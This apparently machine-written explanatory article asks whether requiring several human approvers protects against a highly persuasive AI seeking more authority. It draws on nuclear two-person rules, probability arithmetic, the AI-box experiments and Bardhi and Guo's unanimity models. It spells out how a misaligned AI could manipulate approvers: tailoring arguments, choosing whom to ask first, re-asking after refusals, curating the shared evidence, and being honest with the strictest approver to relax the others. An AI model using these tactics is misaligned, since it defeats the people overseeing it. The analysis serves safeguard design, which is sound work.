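# Persuasion of several approvers by the same highly capable AI

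## What consent from several approvers is meant to guarantee

Multi-party consent is a rule that an action goes ahead only when several people, called approvers, have each agreed to it. Banks and armies have long used it for actions that could do great harm if one person could take them alone. AI governance researchers have begun to propose it for deciding what an AI system may do on its own. For example, several approvers would have to agree before an AI system that drafts payments could send them without a human check.

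An AI system may argue for a change to its own authority. AI systems may also come to persuade people more reliably than the best human persuaders can, an ability known as superhuman persuasion. A system with this ability could make its case to every approver, and researchers disagree about whether requiring three people's consent would then give more protection than requiring one person's.

### The two-person rule

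The most familiar example comes from nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes the Two-Person Concept, which is meant to stop a lone individual from carrying out an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a weapon. Units mark out "no-lone zones" where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. In a Minuteman launch center, the two crew members keep the codes for verifying a launch order in a safe with two locks, and each can open only one. Each also holds a launch key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.

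The rule requires more than a second person's presence. Each team member must have a reliability certification and training, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and step in to stop one. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars from these teams anyone with access to a class of secrets about how to bypass a weapon's protections. The U.S. Air Force's general safety rules limit the number of people at a nuclear operation to the minimum that the work allows, so the Air Force evidently does not assume that each additional person makes an operation safer.

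These safeguards offer no absolute assurance, since the U.S. Department of Defense uses "prevent" to mean minimizing the possibility of an event. The two-person rule also doesn't apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the President alone has the authority to order. The launch crew checks that the order is genuine but does not judge whether the launch is wise.

### From launch keys to an AI system's authority

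Some uses of the rule at AI companies closely follow the nuclear model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorization among the company's controls on access to model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI model. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies how a small group might use AI to seize power, suggests requiring multi-party permission for access to models that lack safety guardrails. The suggestion is aimed at senior executives, whom Forethought considers the most significant threat.

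Other proposals require several people to approve the decision itself. Forethought proposes that if a country merged its AI development into one project, especially high-stakes decisions in that project should need approval from several senior officials or from the legislature. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) comes closest to the case discussed here. Under its scheme, some robots would accept a new capability only after the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator had all signed for it.

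Several of these ideas follow a pattern that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls graduated autonomy, in which overseers relax an AI agent's approval requirements as it shows itself to be reliable. Someone has to judge when the agent's record is good enough, and one option is to require the consent of several parties.

A launch officer compares one code with another, but someone deciding whether to give an AI system new authority has to weigh a case, and so can be talked into the wrong answer.

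### Unanimity and k-of-n

A unanimity rule requires every approver to consent, so each one holds a veto. A k-of-n rule requires consent from any k of the n approvers, for example any two of five. Unanimity is the case where k equals n.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires all approvers to agree by default. A purchase, for example, needs the requester's authorization, the manager's approval and a budget release from finance. A rule that accepts any one approval must be declared openly, since an agent that proceeds on whichever approval it happens to find will act on incomplete authority. *Governable AI* (2025) instead uses a k-of-n rule, under which a set number of authorized people must sign new rules for an AI system before they are valid, much as a parliamentary majority passes a law.

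Requiring every approver's consent lets any one of them block a decision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that enforce a set of rules on their own users, under an arrangement in which any approver could in effect halt the whole industry. According to the paper, this might be welcome because AI development would proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders, but major states would probably refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. In smaller settings, an approver who is on holiday or says no to everything can block decisions in the same way. Organizations choose k-of-n rules largely to avoid this.

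### The dangers the rule was made for

Both kinds of rule address long-standing worries about individuals. A rogue employee needs an accomplice. Someone offering bribes has to pay k people, and each person approached might report the attempt to the authorities. A careful colleague may catch what a careless approver misses. Even against these threats, the protection is limited. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code used in developing a model, but notes that two of them could still conspire to write and approve something malicious.

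In computer systems, approvers usually sign with cryptographic keys, and engineers have tested how secure the signing is. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment with three signers, Alice, Bob and Carol. An attacker who held Alice's key and forged Bob's signature could not meet a threshold of two. The software also caught all 1,000 attempts to count one key twice. The paper concludes that an attacker must compromise at least k distinct people at the same time, where k is the threshold.

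This is good evidence about theft and forgery, but it has no bearing on persuasion. An approver persuaded by the AI willingly signs with a real key, so the signature verifies. The software counts consents but cannot detect why approvers gave them.

Requiring consent from several approvers adds security on the assumption that they will not all fail for the same reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that extra checks help when they examine the relevant issues effectively and fail in sufficiently different ways, and that their number alone provides little assurance. Checks that share a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI reviewers, warning that assigning an action and its review to two separate AI agents gives weaker security than assigning them to two separate humans.

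### The arithmetic of independence

Let p be the probability that the AI wins one approver's consent to a request which that approver would refuse if fully and honestly informed. Suppose p is 0.65, a figure chosen for illustration, and suppose that one approver's answer has no bearing on another's. Under unanimity among three, the AI needs all of them:

$$0.65 \times 0.65 \times 0.65 \approx 0.27$$

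A bad request that would pass a single approver about two times in three now passes about one time in four.

Under a two-of-three rule, the AI can succeed by winning exactly two approvers, which can happen in three ways, or by winning all three:

$$3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 + 0.65^3 \approx 0.44 + 0.27 \approx 0.72$$

So the two-of-three rule does worse than one approver alone. When each approver is more likely than not to give in to a bad request, a majority is even more likely to give in. The rule does better than a single approver only when p is below one half. For two-of-five, p must be below about 0.13, because the AI can try more people and still needs only two.

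The general formula for any k-of-n rule is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

and it gives the following chances that a bad request gets through.

| Rule | p = 0.05 | p = 0.65 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Two of three | 0.007 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.0001 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Two of five | 0.02 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| All five | 0.0000003 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

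The rule was designed for the conditions in the left-hand column, where a corrupt or careless approver is rare and almost any multi-party rule helps a great deal. Toward the right, only unanimity still helps, and by less and less. Under unanimity, it takes 11 independent approvers to bring the chance of a bad approval below one in a hundred when p is 0.65, and 90 when p is 0.95.

Requiring unanimity also blocks some good requests. If each of three approvers would accept a sound request 90 percent of the time, all three accept it only about 73 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if two of the three are enough. These figures are for one attempt. An AI that may ask again after a refusal, with a fresh 27 percent chance each time, has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding within five tries.

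All these numbers depend on the approvers deciding independently. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one approver's consent makes the others' no more likely. In the extreme case, where whatever persuades one approver persuades them all, the probability of unanimous consent rises back to 0.65.

### Sound argument and manipulation

The definition of p is limited to bad requests because an AI that persuades an approver has not necessarily done anything wrong. For example, a hospital's AI system that checks prescriptions might ask to release routine orders without a pharmacist's signature, and present a year of records in which it made fewer errors than the pharmacists did. If the records are accurate and complete, an approver who was skeptical at first and then consents has done what an approver is supposed to do under the rule.

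Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by good reasons. The system would be manipulating the approvers if the records left out the one ward where it did badly, or if it learned that an approver's father died waiting for a delayed drug and built its message around that. Neither would require a false statement.

Sound argument tends to be less persuasive when the request is bad, because there are fewer good reasons to offer, but manipulation can work about as well for a bad request as for a good one. Consent obtained by manipulation is therefore no evidence that the request deserved it. Approvers may not notice the manipulation, because someone who has been skillfully misled can feel that they understand the request just as well as someone who does. The AI may also argue in good faith but be mistaken, and the approvers then accept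 the mistake along with the argument.

### Why approvers cannot simply refuse to listen

Approvers could guard against dangerous arguments from the AI by ignoring them, but the AI may be right, and refusing a sound request can do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly says that any scheme of stronger authorization should account for urgency and for the harm that delay could cause. Approvers who ignored every argument would in effect refuse every request, which would not require three approvers.

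The other objection is that the AI may know the most about the matter. Under graduated autonomy, the evidence for giving an agent wider authority is its own performance, and the agent may be the only party that has read all the logs. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of governance have always assumed that those who govern and those who are governed have similar mental abilities. An approver facing a much more capable system may be unable to check its reasoning or replace it with reasoning as good.

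Some researchers expect people to rely on AI judgment far more than this. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that control becomes infeasible once AIs are capable enough, and that one of the main remaining strategies is to defer to them almost entirely, including on strategic decisions. This strategy depends on the AIs not scheming against the people who defer to them. An approver would want to know that above all, but it is also the question on which the AI's own account is least informative.

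Having an approver also doesn't guarantee that anyone is paying attention. *AI Security Priorities* warns of reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping when people spend their days authorizing actions they did not initiate. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposes that the AI ask a person before consequential actions, such as a large transaction or a firing, and use a quiz to check that the person understood. The quiz would catch an approver who had not read the request, but not one who had carefully read a misleading request.

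Approvers deciding whether to give an AI system more authority have to listen to it, at least to some extent. Multiplying the approvers' separate chances of error to get the chance that they all err assumes that their errors are independent. That assumption was reasonable for older dangers, since one officer's gambling debts do not make a colleague corrupt. But an AI system that argues for its own promotion can reach every approver with the same skill and the same aim, so their errors may be linked and their joint consent may guarantee less.

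## The case that a persuasive AI turns several approvers into one

Some people who expect AI systems to become superhuman persuaders think that extra approvers add almost no protection, because a system that understands people well enough to win over one approver can win over the others too. This view grew out of an argument about a single person guarding a single AI system, and the best-known evidence for it dates from 2002.

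### The AI-box experiments

In early discussions of AI risk, people often proposed keeping an advanced system in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers, who would release it once they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that a system much smarter than humans would persuade them to let it out. When others insisted that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI and let them try to refuse.

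Yudkowsky held each session in a private chat channel with one other person, the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to refuse, but had to keep talking for at least two hours, and earned a small payment if the AI was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean for $20 in July. Both let the AI out. McFadzean's session lasted about four hours, according to an email Yudkowsky wrote that month.

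After the second session, Yudkowsky published suggested rules for future ones. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or favors, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced. The AI's player decides the result of any test of the AI. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say that the AI has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't then claim that it killed the patients.

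The persuader in these sessions was only human. If a person can get a skeptic to do what the skeptic had ruled out just by typing, a more capable system should manage it more often. The sessions also show that an argument can persuade someone who would never have thought of it, so "I can't imagine what would persuade me" is weak evidence that nothing would.

Yudkowsky's conversations with the gatekeepers are weak evidence of how often such persuasion works. He kept them secret, explaining in an email that readers of a transcript would tell themselves that they wouldn't have given in. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy also stops anyone from finding out whether he won by argument, emotional pressure or something that works only in a game. Hal Finney, who took part in the same email discussion, asked how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they changed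 their minds.

The stakes were also tiny. Yudkowsky later played three more sessions with far more money at stake, and one of the three gatekeepers released the AI. That gatekeeper had started out caring little about the money. Three releases in five sessions are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Yudkowsky calls the results of such tests "strictly anecdotal evidence".

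The AI-box sessions provide no direct evidence about persuading several approvers, because the rules allow only one gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may not talk to friends or bring in a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend that the week has passed. A rule requiring several approvers could add both consultation and time to think. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants worth trying, including one in which the AI can talk secretly with any member, who may then report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely. He left it to other people to run them.

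### Trust that builds up before the request

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raises the worry in more general terms. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control and win support. Bostrom measures these powers against the abilities of other agents nearby, so the AI need not be a perfect persuader. An AI that was poor at dealing with people but good at AI research might also build the social skills it lacked.

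Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports Bostrom's view that confinement could help early in the development of a superintelligent machine but would not hold it for long, because the machine might find ways to trick any human gatekeeper. If he is right, the same risk applies to each member of a committee.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, develops this view further. It argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. The AI it describes has long given a busy politician good advice, including a warning about an infrastructure bill that the politician ignored at a cost of $40 million. One day the AI claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report shows that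 his advice has been poor, and constituents' emails demand action on an issue the adviser wanted to leave alone. All of this support leads back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI offers the weakest arguments available.

On this account, persuasion succeeds because trusting the AI is usually sensible. Approvers under graduated autonomy are in a similar position, since they are considering giving the system more authority because it has done well. The post's author adds that people who distrust their AI will work more slowly than people who trust it, so competition will tend to reduce distrust.

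The post gives a scenario and reasons for it, but no measurements of its own. It assumes the worst case, in which the AI is set on making people believe particular falsehoods, different AIs collude, and nobody has put safeguards in place. Even then, its author doubts that an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and expects it to succeed only with claims somewhat beyond what people find acceptable today. But a request for slightly more authority falls well within that limit, and a series of such requests can add up to a large increase.

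Some people who hold this view think a small edge over human persuaders would be enough. They argue that Lenin and Napoleon took control of states with only human abilities, and that an AI could back many human allies at once and concentrate on those who made progress. They think winning over the heads of one or two AI companies would be easier than taking over a state. Skeptics answer that societies notice new kinds of influence and push back. They add that evolution has worked on human persuasion for far longer than on human mathematics, so superhuman persuasion may come relatively late. The historical comparison also fits poorly with a unanimity rule, under which one stubborn opponent can stop a request. Dictators have seldom won their opponents' consent, and have more often outnumbered, jailed or killed them.

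### From one approver to several

Suppose the hospital AI's request to release routine prescriptions without a pharmacist's signature is a bad one this time, and the hospital requires consent from its chief pharmacist, medical director and finance director. The case for treating their three consents as one has several steps.

The AI can tailor its argument to each approver, telling the pharmacist about error rates, the medical director about patients waiting to go home, and the finance director about overtime. Each message may be true but incomplete. A human lobbyist does this too, but the AI may have worked with all three for a year and know what kind of evidence has convinced each of them. An organization might choose approvers with different outlooks so that they catch different faults, but the AI can give each of them an argument that suits their outlook.

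The AI can also choose whom to ask first. If the medical director is the keenest, the AI can start there and then mention the director's consent to the other two. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, people's beliefs depend partly on what their colleagues and people in authority believe, and the medical director is both. The pharmacist may reasonably assume that the medical director looked into the matter. But if the director consented because the AI was persuasive, that consent adds no new information about the request.

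After a refusal, the AI can ask again with a narrower request, at a better moment, or with a new argument aimed at whoever said no. Because the AI needs to succeed only once, the approvers have to judge every attempt correctly.

Lastly, the AI can supply the evidence that all three approvers use. It may have written the error statistics, the summary of the incident reports and the briefing that each director's staff prepared. It can persuade them without inventing anything, by highlighting some results and leaving out others. This is the most serious step because it works even on careful approvers who never speak to one another. Each believes she has checked the request independently, but all three have checked it against the same record. The post cites a January 2026 announcement by Pete Hegseth, the U.S. Defense Secretary, that the AI model Grok would join Google's generative AI inside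 the Pentagon's network. Officials in one institution may soon get much of their information from the same few AI systems.

These steps do different kinds of damage. Tailoring raises each approver's chance of giving in but can leave their errors separate, in which case unanimity still helps. Shared evidence links the errors. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the AI can prepare a record misleading enough to win over anyone who relies on it, and that otherwise each approver gives in independently with a chance of 12.5 percent. One approver then consents to the bad request 65 percent of the time, as in the earlier illustration:

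$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.65$$

All three consent about 60 percent of the time:

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.60$$

Three independent approvers would all have consented 27 percent of the time. If the approvers relied on the same record, the rate of unanimous consent would not fall below 60 percent, however many were added.

The calculation depends on the AI's control of the record. If the chief pharmacist reads the error log in a system that the AI cannot alter, the misleading record may not persuade her, and under unanimity her refusal alone blocks approval. Coordination may also be harder than the argument suggests. The post's author concedes that persuading many people at once is harder when the AI's instances, copies of the model running in different conversations, share no memory, though they could still coordinate through shared documents.

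### Asking again after a refusal

Even with fully independent approvers, repeated asking can undo much of what unanimity provides. The earlier figure of about 80 percent within five tries follows from the 72.5 percent chance that a single request to all three approvers fails:

$$1 - 0.725^5 \approx 0.80$$

That is higher than the 65 percent chance of winning over one approver in one attempt.

This illustration assumes that on every request the approvers forget the earlier refusals, become no more suspicious, and all decide again. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If consents stay valid, so that the AI has to return only to those who refused, each approver gives in within five attempts about 99.5 percent of the time, and all three do so about 98 percent of the time. If each refusal instead halves the chance that the next request succeeds, the chance of success within five requests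 is about 45 percent. If each approver has a settled view that new arguments don't change, five requests do no better than one, and the chance stays at 27 percent.

The 80 percent figure reflects the procedure more than the AI's skill. A rule that keeps earlier approvals valid while the AI tries to persuade the remaining approvers is much weaker than one that requires everyone to decide again. None of these numbers are based on experiments.

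### The limit with one rational approver

The steps above make it plausible that an AI could persuade several approvers, but they don't establish how much persuasion can achieve with people who reason well. In 2011, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow answered that question precisely for one kind of persuader and a single listener.

Suppose an approver thinks a proposal has a 30 percent chance of being good, and consents only when she is at least 75 percent sure that it is. The persuader wants her consent whether the proposal is good or bad. He cannot falsify evidence, but he can design the test that produces it. He must fix the design before he knows the result, and the approver knows the design.

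Suppose 30 of 100 such proposals are good. Without a test, the approver refuses them all. A perfect test would pass only the 30 good ones. The persuader does better with a deliberately lax test that passes all 30 good proposals and ten of the 70 bad ones. Since 30 of the 40 that pass are good, a pass makes her exactly 75 percent sure, which is just enough for her to consent. If the test were any laxer, a pass would leave her below 75 percent and she would refuse everything.

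No cleverer test can beat this. Let P be the share of proposals that she approves. At least three quarters of them must be good, and only 30 percent of all proposals are good, so

$$0.75 \times P \le 0.3, \qquad P \le \frac{0.3}{0.75} = 0.4$$

The limit depends only on how likely the proposal was to be good at the start and how sure the approver insists on being, so eloquence doesn't affect it. Asking repeatedly doesn't raise the limit either, provided that she remembers every earlier attempt and weighs it correctly. Over any number of tests, the chance that she ever becomes 75 percent sure is at most 40 percent.

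The persuader still gains from the lax test. The approver consents to ten bad proposals that a perfect test would have stopped, although nobody has told her anything false.

### Several approvers who judge the same question

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) extended this analysis to a group whose members must all agree. One of its examples is an industry representative who needs the approval of several regulators and supplies most of what they know. The approvers may differ in how much they would lose from a bad project, and so in how sure they want to be before approving it.

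Suppose first that all the approvers judge the same question, such as whether the hospital's AI is safe to release prescriptions on its own. One needs to be 50 percent sure, another 60 percent and the third 75 percent. Facing each approver alone, the persuader could get 60, 50 and 40 percent of proposals through, respectively. Bardhi and Guo show that a persuader who needs all three approvals does exactly as well as one who faces only the strictest approver, so the figure is 40 percent. A test that makes the strictest approver 75 percent sure is more than enough for the others, so the persuader can direct all the evidence at her and the other two will agree to whatever she accepts.

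This is the most exact form of the collapse argument, and it does not depend on the approvers being gullible. Alone, the approvers would let through about 43, 29 and 14 percent of the bad proposals. If their errors were independent, less than 2 percent would get past all three. In fact 14 percent do, the same share that the strictest approver would let through alone.

However, the group is as hard to persuade as its strictest member, which makes it a better safeguard than a typical approver alone. Adding an approver who insists on being 90 percent sure would cut the persuader's chance of approval from 40 to about 33 percent. Adding ten more who want to be 60 percent sure would change nothing. Under unanimity, an extra approver never helps the persuader in this model. Bardhi and Guo note an exception in earlier work by Caillaud and Tirole, who assumed that checking the evidence takes the approver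 some effort. A pessimist who would refuse rather than check on her own may consent once a more open-minded colleague has checked. The persuader can then do better with two approvers than with one.

The model also contradicts part of the step-by-step argument. Bardhi and Guo prove that under unanimity it makes no difference to the persuader whom he approaches first, or whether his recommendations are private or public. An approver's consent matters only if everyone else consents too, so a rational approver already decides as if they had, and she learns nothing new when a colleague agrees. Few people reason so strictly, and a chief pharmacist who hears that the medical director has signed may well treat that as new information. If the order of asking gives an AI an advantage under unanimity, it is because approvers don't reason ideally.

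### Approvers with separate questions

Now let each approver judge a question of her own. The pharmacist judges errors, the medical director the effect on waiting times, and the finance director the cost. Suppose that each question has a 30 percent chance of a good answer, that no answer bears on the others, and that the persuader may show each approver evidence only about her own question. Bardhi and Guo find that he then does best to treat each approver as if she were the only one. The separate limits multiply:

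$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

Together, the three approvers let 12 percent of proposals through, while the strictest alone would have let through 40 percent. This is the protection people hope for when they ask for several approvals, and it comes as much from dividing the questions among the approvers as from the number of approvers.

Even so, a unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it seems. Each approver has met her own standard, but a proposal that all three approve has good answers to all three questions only 22.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75), and no one in the group is responsible for being sure about the whole proposal.

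The 12 percent figure also depends on keeping the evidence separate. Bardhi and Guo compare this with "general persuasion", in which the evidence each approver receives may depend on the answers to everyone's questions. In practice this might be a single readiness score for the AI system that combines errors, waiting times and cost. With the same numbers, the persuader's best result in their model rises to about 26 percent. Of 1,000 proposals, he gets about 257 approved. Of those, 27 have good answers to all three questions, 189 to two and 41 to one. Among the approved proposals, each approver's question has a good answer often enough to satisfy her, and the persuader can spread the bad answers among the three approvers.

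Approvers' questions about an AI system's authority are rarely independent. A hidden aim, for example, may make the system a bad choice for every approver. Bardhi and Guo show that when the right answers for different approvers are linked closely enough, giving each approver separate evidence no longer restrains the persuader, because the others approve once the strictest is convinced.

Where the link is strong but looser than that, the persuader may do best to tell the strictest approver the whole truth about her question. This is his best plan in one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, where three approvers each want to be about 98 percent sure. The other two know that she will veto the proposal if her answer is bad, and because their answers tend to agree with hers, they become less demanding. They still consent 61 and 64 percent of the time when their own answers are bad. Bardhi and Guo call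 the strictest approver an "information guard". Citing her consent to win over the others has a rational basis here, because her consent really is informative. An AI could therefore deal honestly with the most skeptical approver to get less scrutiny from everyone else.

### Rules that need only some of the consents

A k-of-n rule with k smaller than n does far worse in this model. Bardhi and Guo prove that the persuader can then bring the chance of approval as close to certainty as he likes, if he can coordinate his messages to the approvers and base each one on everyone's questions.

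Take two approvers, Ann and Ben, where the consent of either is enough. Both judge the same question and both want to be 75 percent sure, with the same 30 percent starting chance. The persuader privately recommends approval or refusal to each, according to probabilities that both of them know:

| The proposal is | Approval advised to neither | To Ann only | To Ben only | To both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
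| Good | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9799 |
| Bad | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9898 |

The AI almost always advises both Ann and Ben to approve. Ann receives this advice equally often for good and bad proposals, so her estimate of the chance that a proposal is good stays at 30 percent. But she reasons that her consent changes the outcome only if Ben refuses. When the AI advises her to approve but does not advise Ben to, the proposal is good about 98 percent of the time, because this combination is a hundred times more common for good proposals than for bad ones. She therefore consents, and Ben does so for the same reason. More than 99 percent of proposals pass, although 70 percent of them are bad.

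The strategy works because the persuader can win more consents than he needs. Each approver's vote then almost never affects the outcome, and he can design the rare cases in which it does. He can't do this under unanimity, because he needs every consent. Bardhi and Guo argue from this result for requiring unanimity whenever a persuader speaks to approvers privately and can present evidence on every aspect of the project. They also find that he cannot guarantee approval under any k-of-n rule if each approver receives evidence only about her own question.

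Ann's reasoning is much more strategic than most people's, and it assumes that she cares only about the final outcome. An approver who asked herself only whether she was 75 percent sure would refuse. With approvers like this, the k-of-n rule still does worse than unanimity, though by less. Suppose again that three approvers want to be 50, 60 and 75 percent sure about the same question, and that any two are enough to approve a proposal. Of 100 proposals, 30 are good, and the persuader gets all three to approve those. The persuader then gets the two most lenient to approve 20 of the bad ones, and the most lenient and the strictest to approve another ten. The proposals each approver accepts are good as often as she requires, yet 60 pass, where unanimity would allow 40. If the persuader had to send everyone the same message, 50 would pass.

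### How closely the model fits an AI

Bardhi and Guo assume that the persuader commits to a publicly known test before he knows whether the project is good. They defend this assumption with examples that fit it, such as a research department that designs the trials of an invention before it knows how good the invention is. But an AI that asks for more authority may already know its own record, and can then choose what to show.

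If the approvers understand this, the model overstates the AI's power. They learn nothing from a recommendation they would have received whether or not the proposal was good, so they still see a 30 percent chance that it is good and refuse. If they mistake a hand-picked record for a fair test, the model understates the AI's power. An approver may believe she is looking at the test that passes one bad proposal in seven, when the AI has arranged for every proposal to pass. She would then consent to all 100, including the 70 bad ones.

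Bardhi and Guo consider a milder version of the problem, in which each approver can see only the arrangement that applies to her. The persuader then has a reason to shade the evidence he had promised to give the strictest approver in full, because the others will not notice. His plan of complete honesty toward her therefore fails, though in some cases he still gains by giving her more accurate evidence than her own standard demands.

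In the model, approvers also draw exactly the right conclusions from what they see, and the 40 percent limit holds only because they do. A tired approver, or one who counts three reports from the same AI as three confirmations, can become 75 percent sure of far more than 40 proposals in 100. For such people the model understates what an AI can do, and experiments would be needed to measure by how much. The model overstates what an AI can do with approvers who refuse out of habit or principle, whatever the evidence, because it doesn't include such people.

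The model makes two further assumptions that favor the persuader. The first is that he knows exactly how sure each approver wants to be. An AI that guessed 70 percent for someone who insists on 75 would choose too lax a test, and she would refuse everything. The second is that the approvers have no information except what he gives them. An approver who can check the pharmacy's records herself may discover that a proposal is bad after it has passed the AI's test, and the model doesn't account for this. Its results apply best to approvers who depend on the AI for everything they know about the request.

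## The case that each added approver still protects

The persuader in Bardhi and Guo's model works under nearly ideal conditions. People who believe each added approver still protects against persuasion doubt that an AI will find such conditions in a real hospital or government department. They think people are hard to persuade reliably, and that an AI that needs several approvals has to persuade every approver while hiding the attempt from all of them.

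### How good a persuader can get

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argue that much of the error in both tasks is irreducible because the outcome depends partly on chance, so skill improves results only up to a point, and that trained people are already close to that point.

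A chess engine beats people almost every time because the rules never change and the whole position is on the board. An approver's answer, by contrast, may depend on how tired she is, a colleague's remark that morning or a bad experience with software ten years ago, and an AI can't observe all of that. Skeptics similarly attribute salespeople's results mostly to finding the right customers and approaching many of them.

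People also resist once they notice that someone is trying to influence them. In the experiments in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones by 18 percentage points. This lead vanished when the ads used scarcity claims such as "only a few left", which the paper attributes to shoppers recognizing the tactic. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on persuasion.

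The resistance looks weak, though. Preference for the AI's ads fell by about 21 points when participants detected that AI had made them, but it stayed above the human baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that labeling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect in earlier research. The AI's ads also led by about 25 points when they appealed to authority or to what other people think. An AI that tells the chief pharmacist that the medical director has consented is making both appeals.

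Evidence from outside the laboratory favors the skeptics more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 U.S. midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90 percent of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 percent replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention or shifting views they already hold.

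Election results have many causes, so they are poor evidence about the effect of any one cause. They are also weaker evidence about approvers than about voters. Voters can ignore a text message, but approvers have to read the AI's request as part of their job, so the difficulty of getting attention does little to protect them. Settled views might protect them more. A finance director who has turned down unsupervised payments for ten years is harder to persuade than a volunteer in an experiment.

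The prediction covers only acts against the listener's own interest, but a chief pharmacist who lets the hospital's AI release prescriptions may gain free evenings while the patients bear the risk. It also compares AI with trained humans, and trained swindlers already succeed with some people. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for people's limited patience, and an AI that never tires has an obvious advantage there.

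*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls the prediction baseless and says that events are already proving it wrong. The reply cites a study in which GPT-4, when it could personalize its arguments, out-argued people in most one-on-one debates. It also cites suicides linked to chatbots and a man whose chatbot may have encouraged his attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Listeners in the debates had nothing at stake, a criticism Narayanan and Kapoor make of much of the research on AI persuasion. The other cases involve people acting disastrously against their own interests, but a few cases don't show how often AI persuasion succeeds or how it compares with persuasion by a trained human.

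Their claim looks weaker for persuasion in general, since frontier AI has beaten well-prepared experts who had incentives to win, even at raising real money for charity. But people often give to charity anyway, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out about an earlier test. An experiment that settled the narrower claim would need to involve professionals who stand to lose something they value by consenting, and nobody has run one yet.

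### One refusal is enough

Even if AI becomes superhuman at persuasion, it would have to be very reliable to win unanimous approval. To have an even chance of persuading five independent approvers, an AI needs an 87 percent chance with each of them. To have a 90 percent chance with the group, it needs 98 percent with each. Suppose the best human persuader could get a bad request past an approver 30 percent of the time and an AI could do it 60 percent of the time. With one approver, the AI doubles the risk. With five, it raises the risk 32-fold, from 0.24 percent to 7.8 percent. Requiring five approvals is therefore much less safe against the AI than against human persuaders, but the risk is still far lower than the 60 percent with a single approver.

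These figures assume independence, which the collapse argument denies. The case for an added approver doesn't need it, however. Let $P_{n-1}$ be the chance that a bad request wins the first $n-1$ approvers, and let $q_n$ be the chance that the last approver consents when all the others have. Then the chance that it wins everyone is

$$P_n = P_{n-1} \times q_n$$

An extra veto never makes a bad approval more likely, provided that the other approvers behave as they would have without it. This holds however closely the approvers' errors are linked, because $q_n$ can't exceed one. Bardhi and Guo found a strategic version of the same result, in which a persuader never gains from an additional approver under unanimity.

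How much an added approver helps depends on $q_n$. In the earlier illustration, the AI had a 60 percent chance of preparing a record that misled everyone who relied on it, and a bad request got past two approvers about 60.6 percent of the time. A third approver who relies on the same record consents 99 percent of the time when the first two have, so she lowers that rate only to 60.1 percent. If she reads the original error log instead and refuses half of the bad requests that the others accepted, the rate falls to about 30 percent. Two organizations with the same rule and the same number of approvers can therefore get very different amounts of protection from the third.

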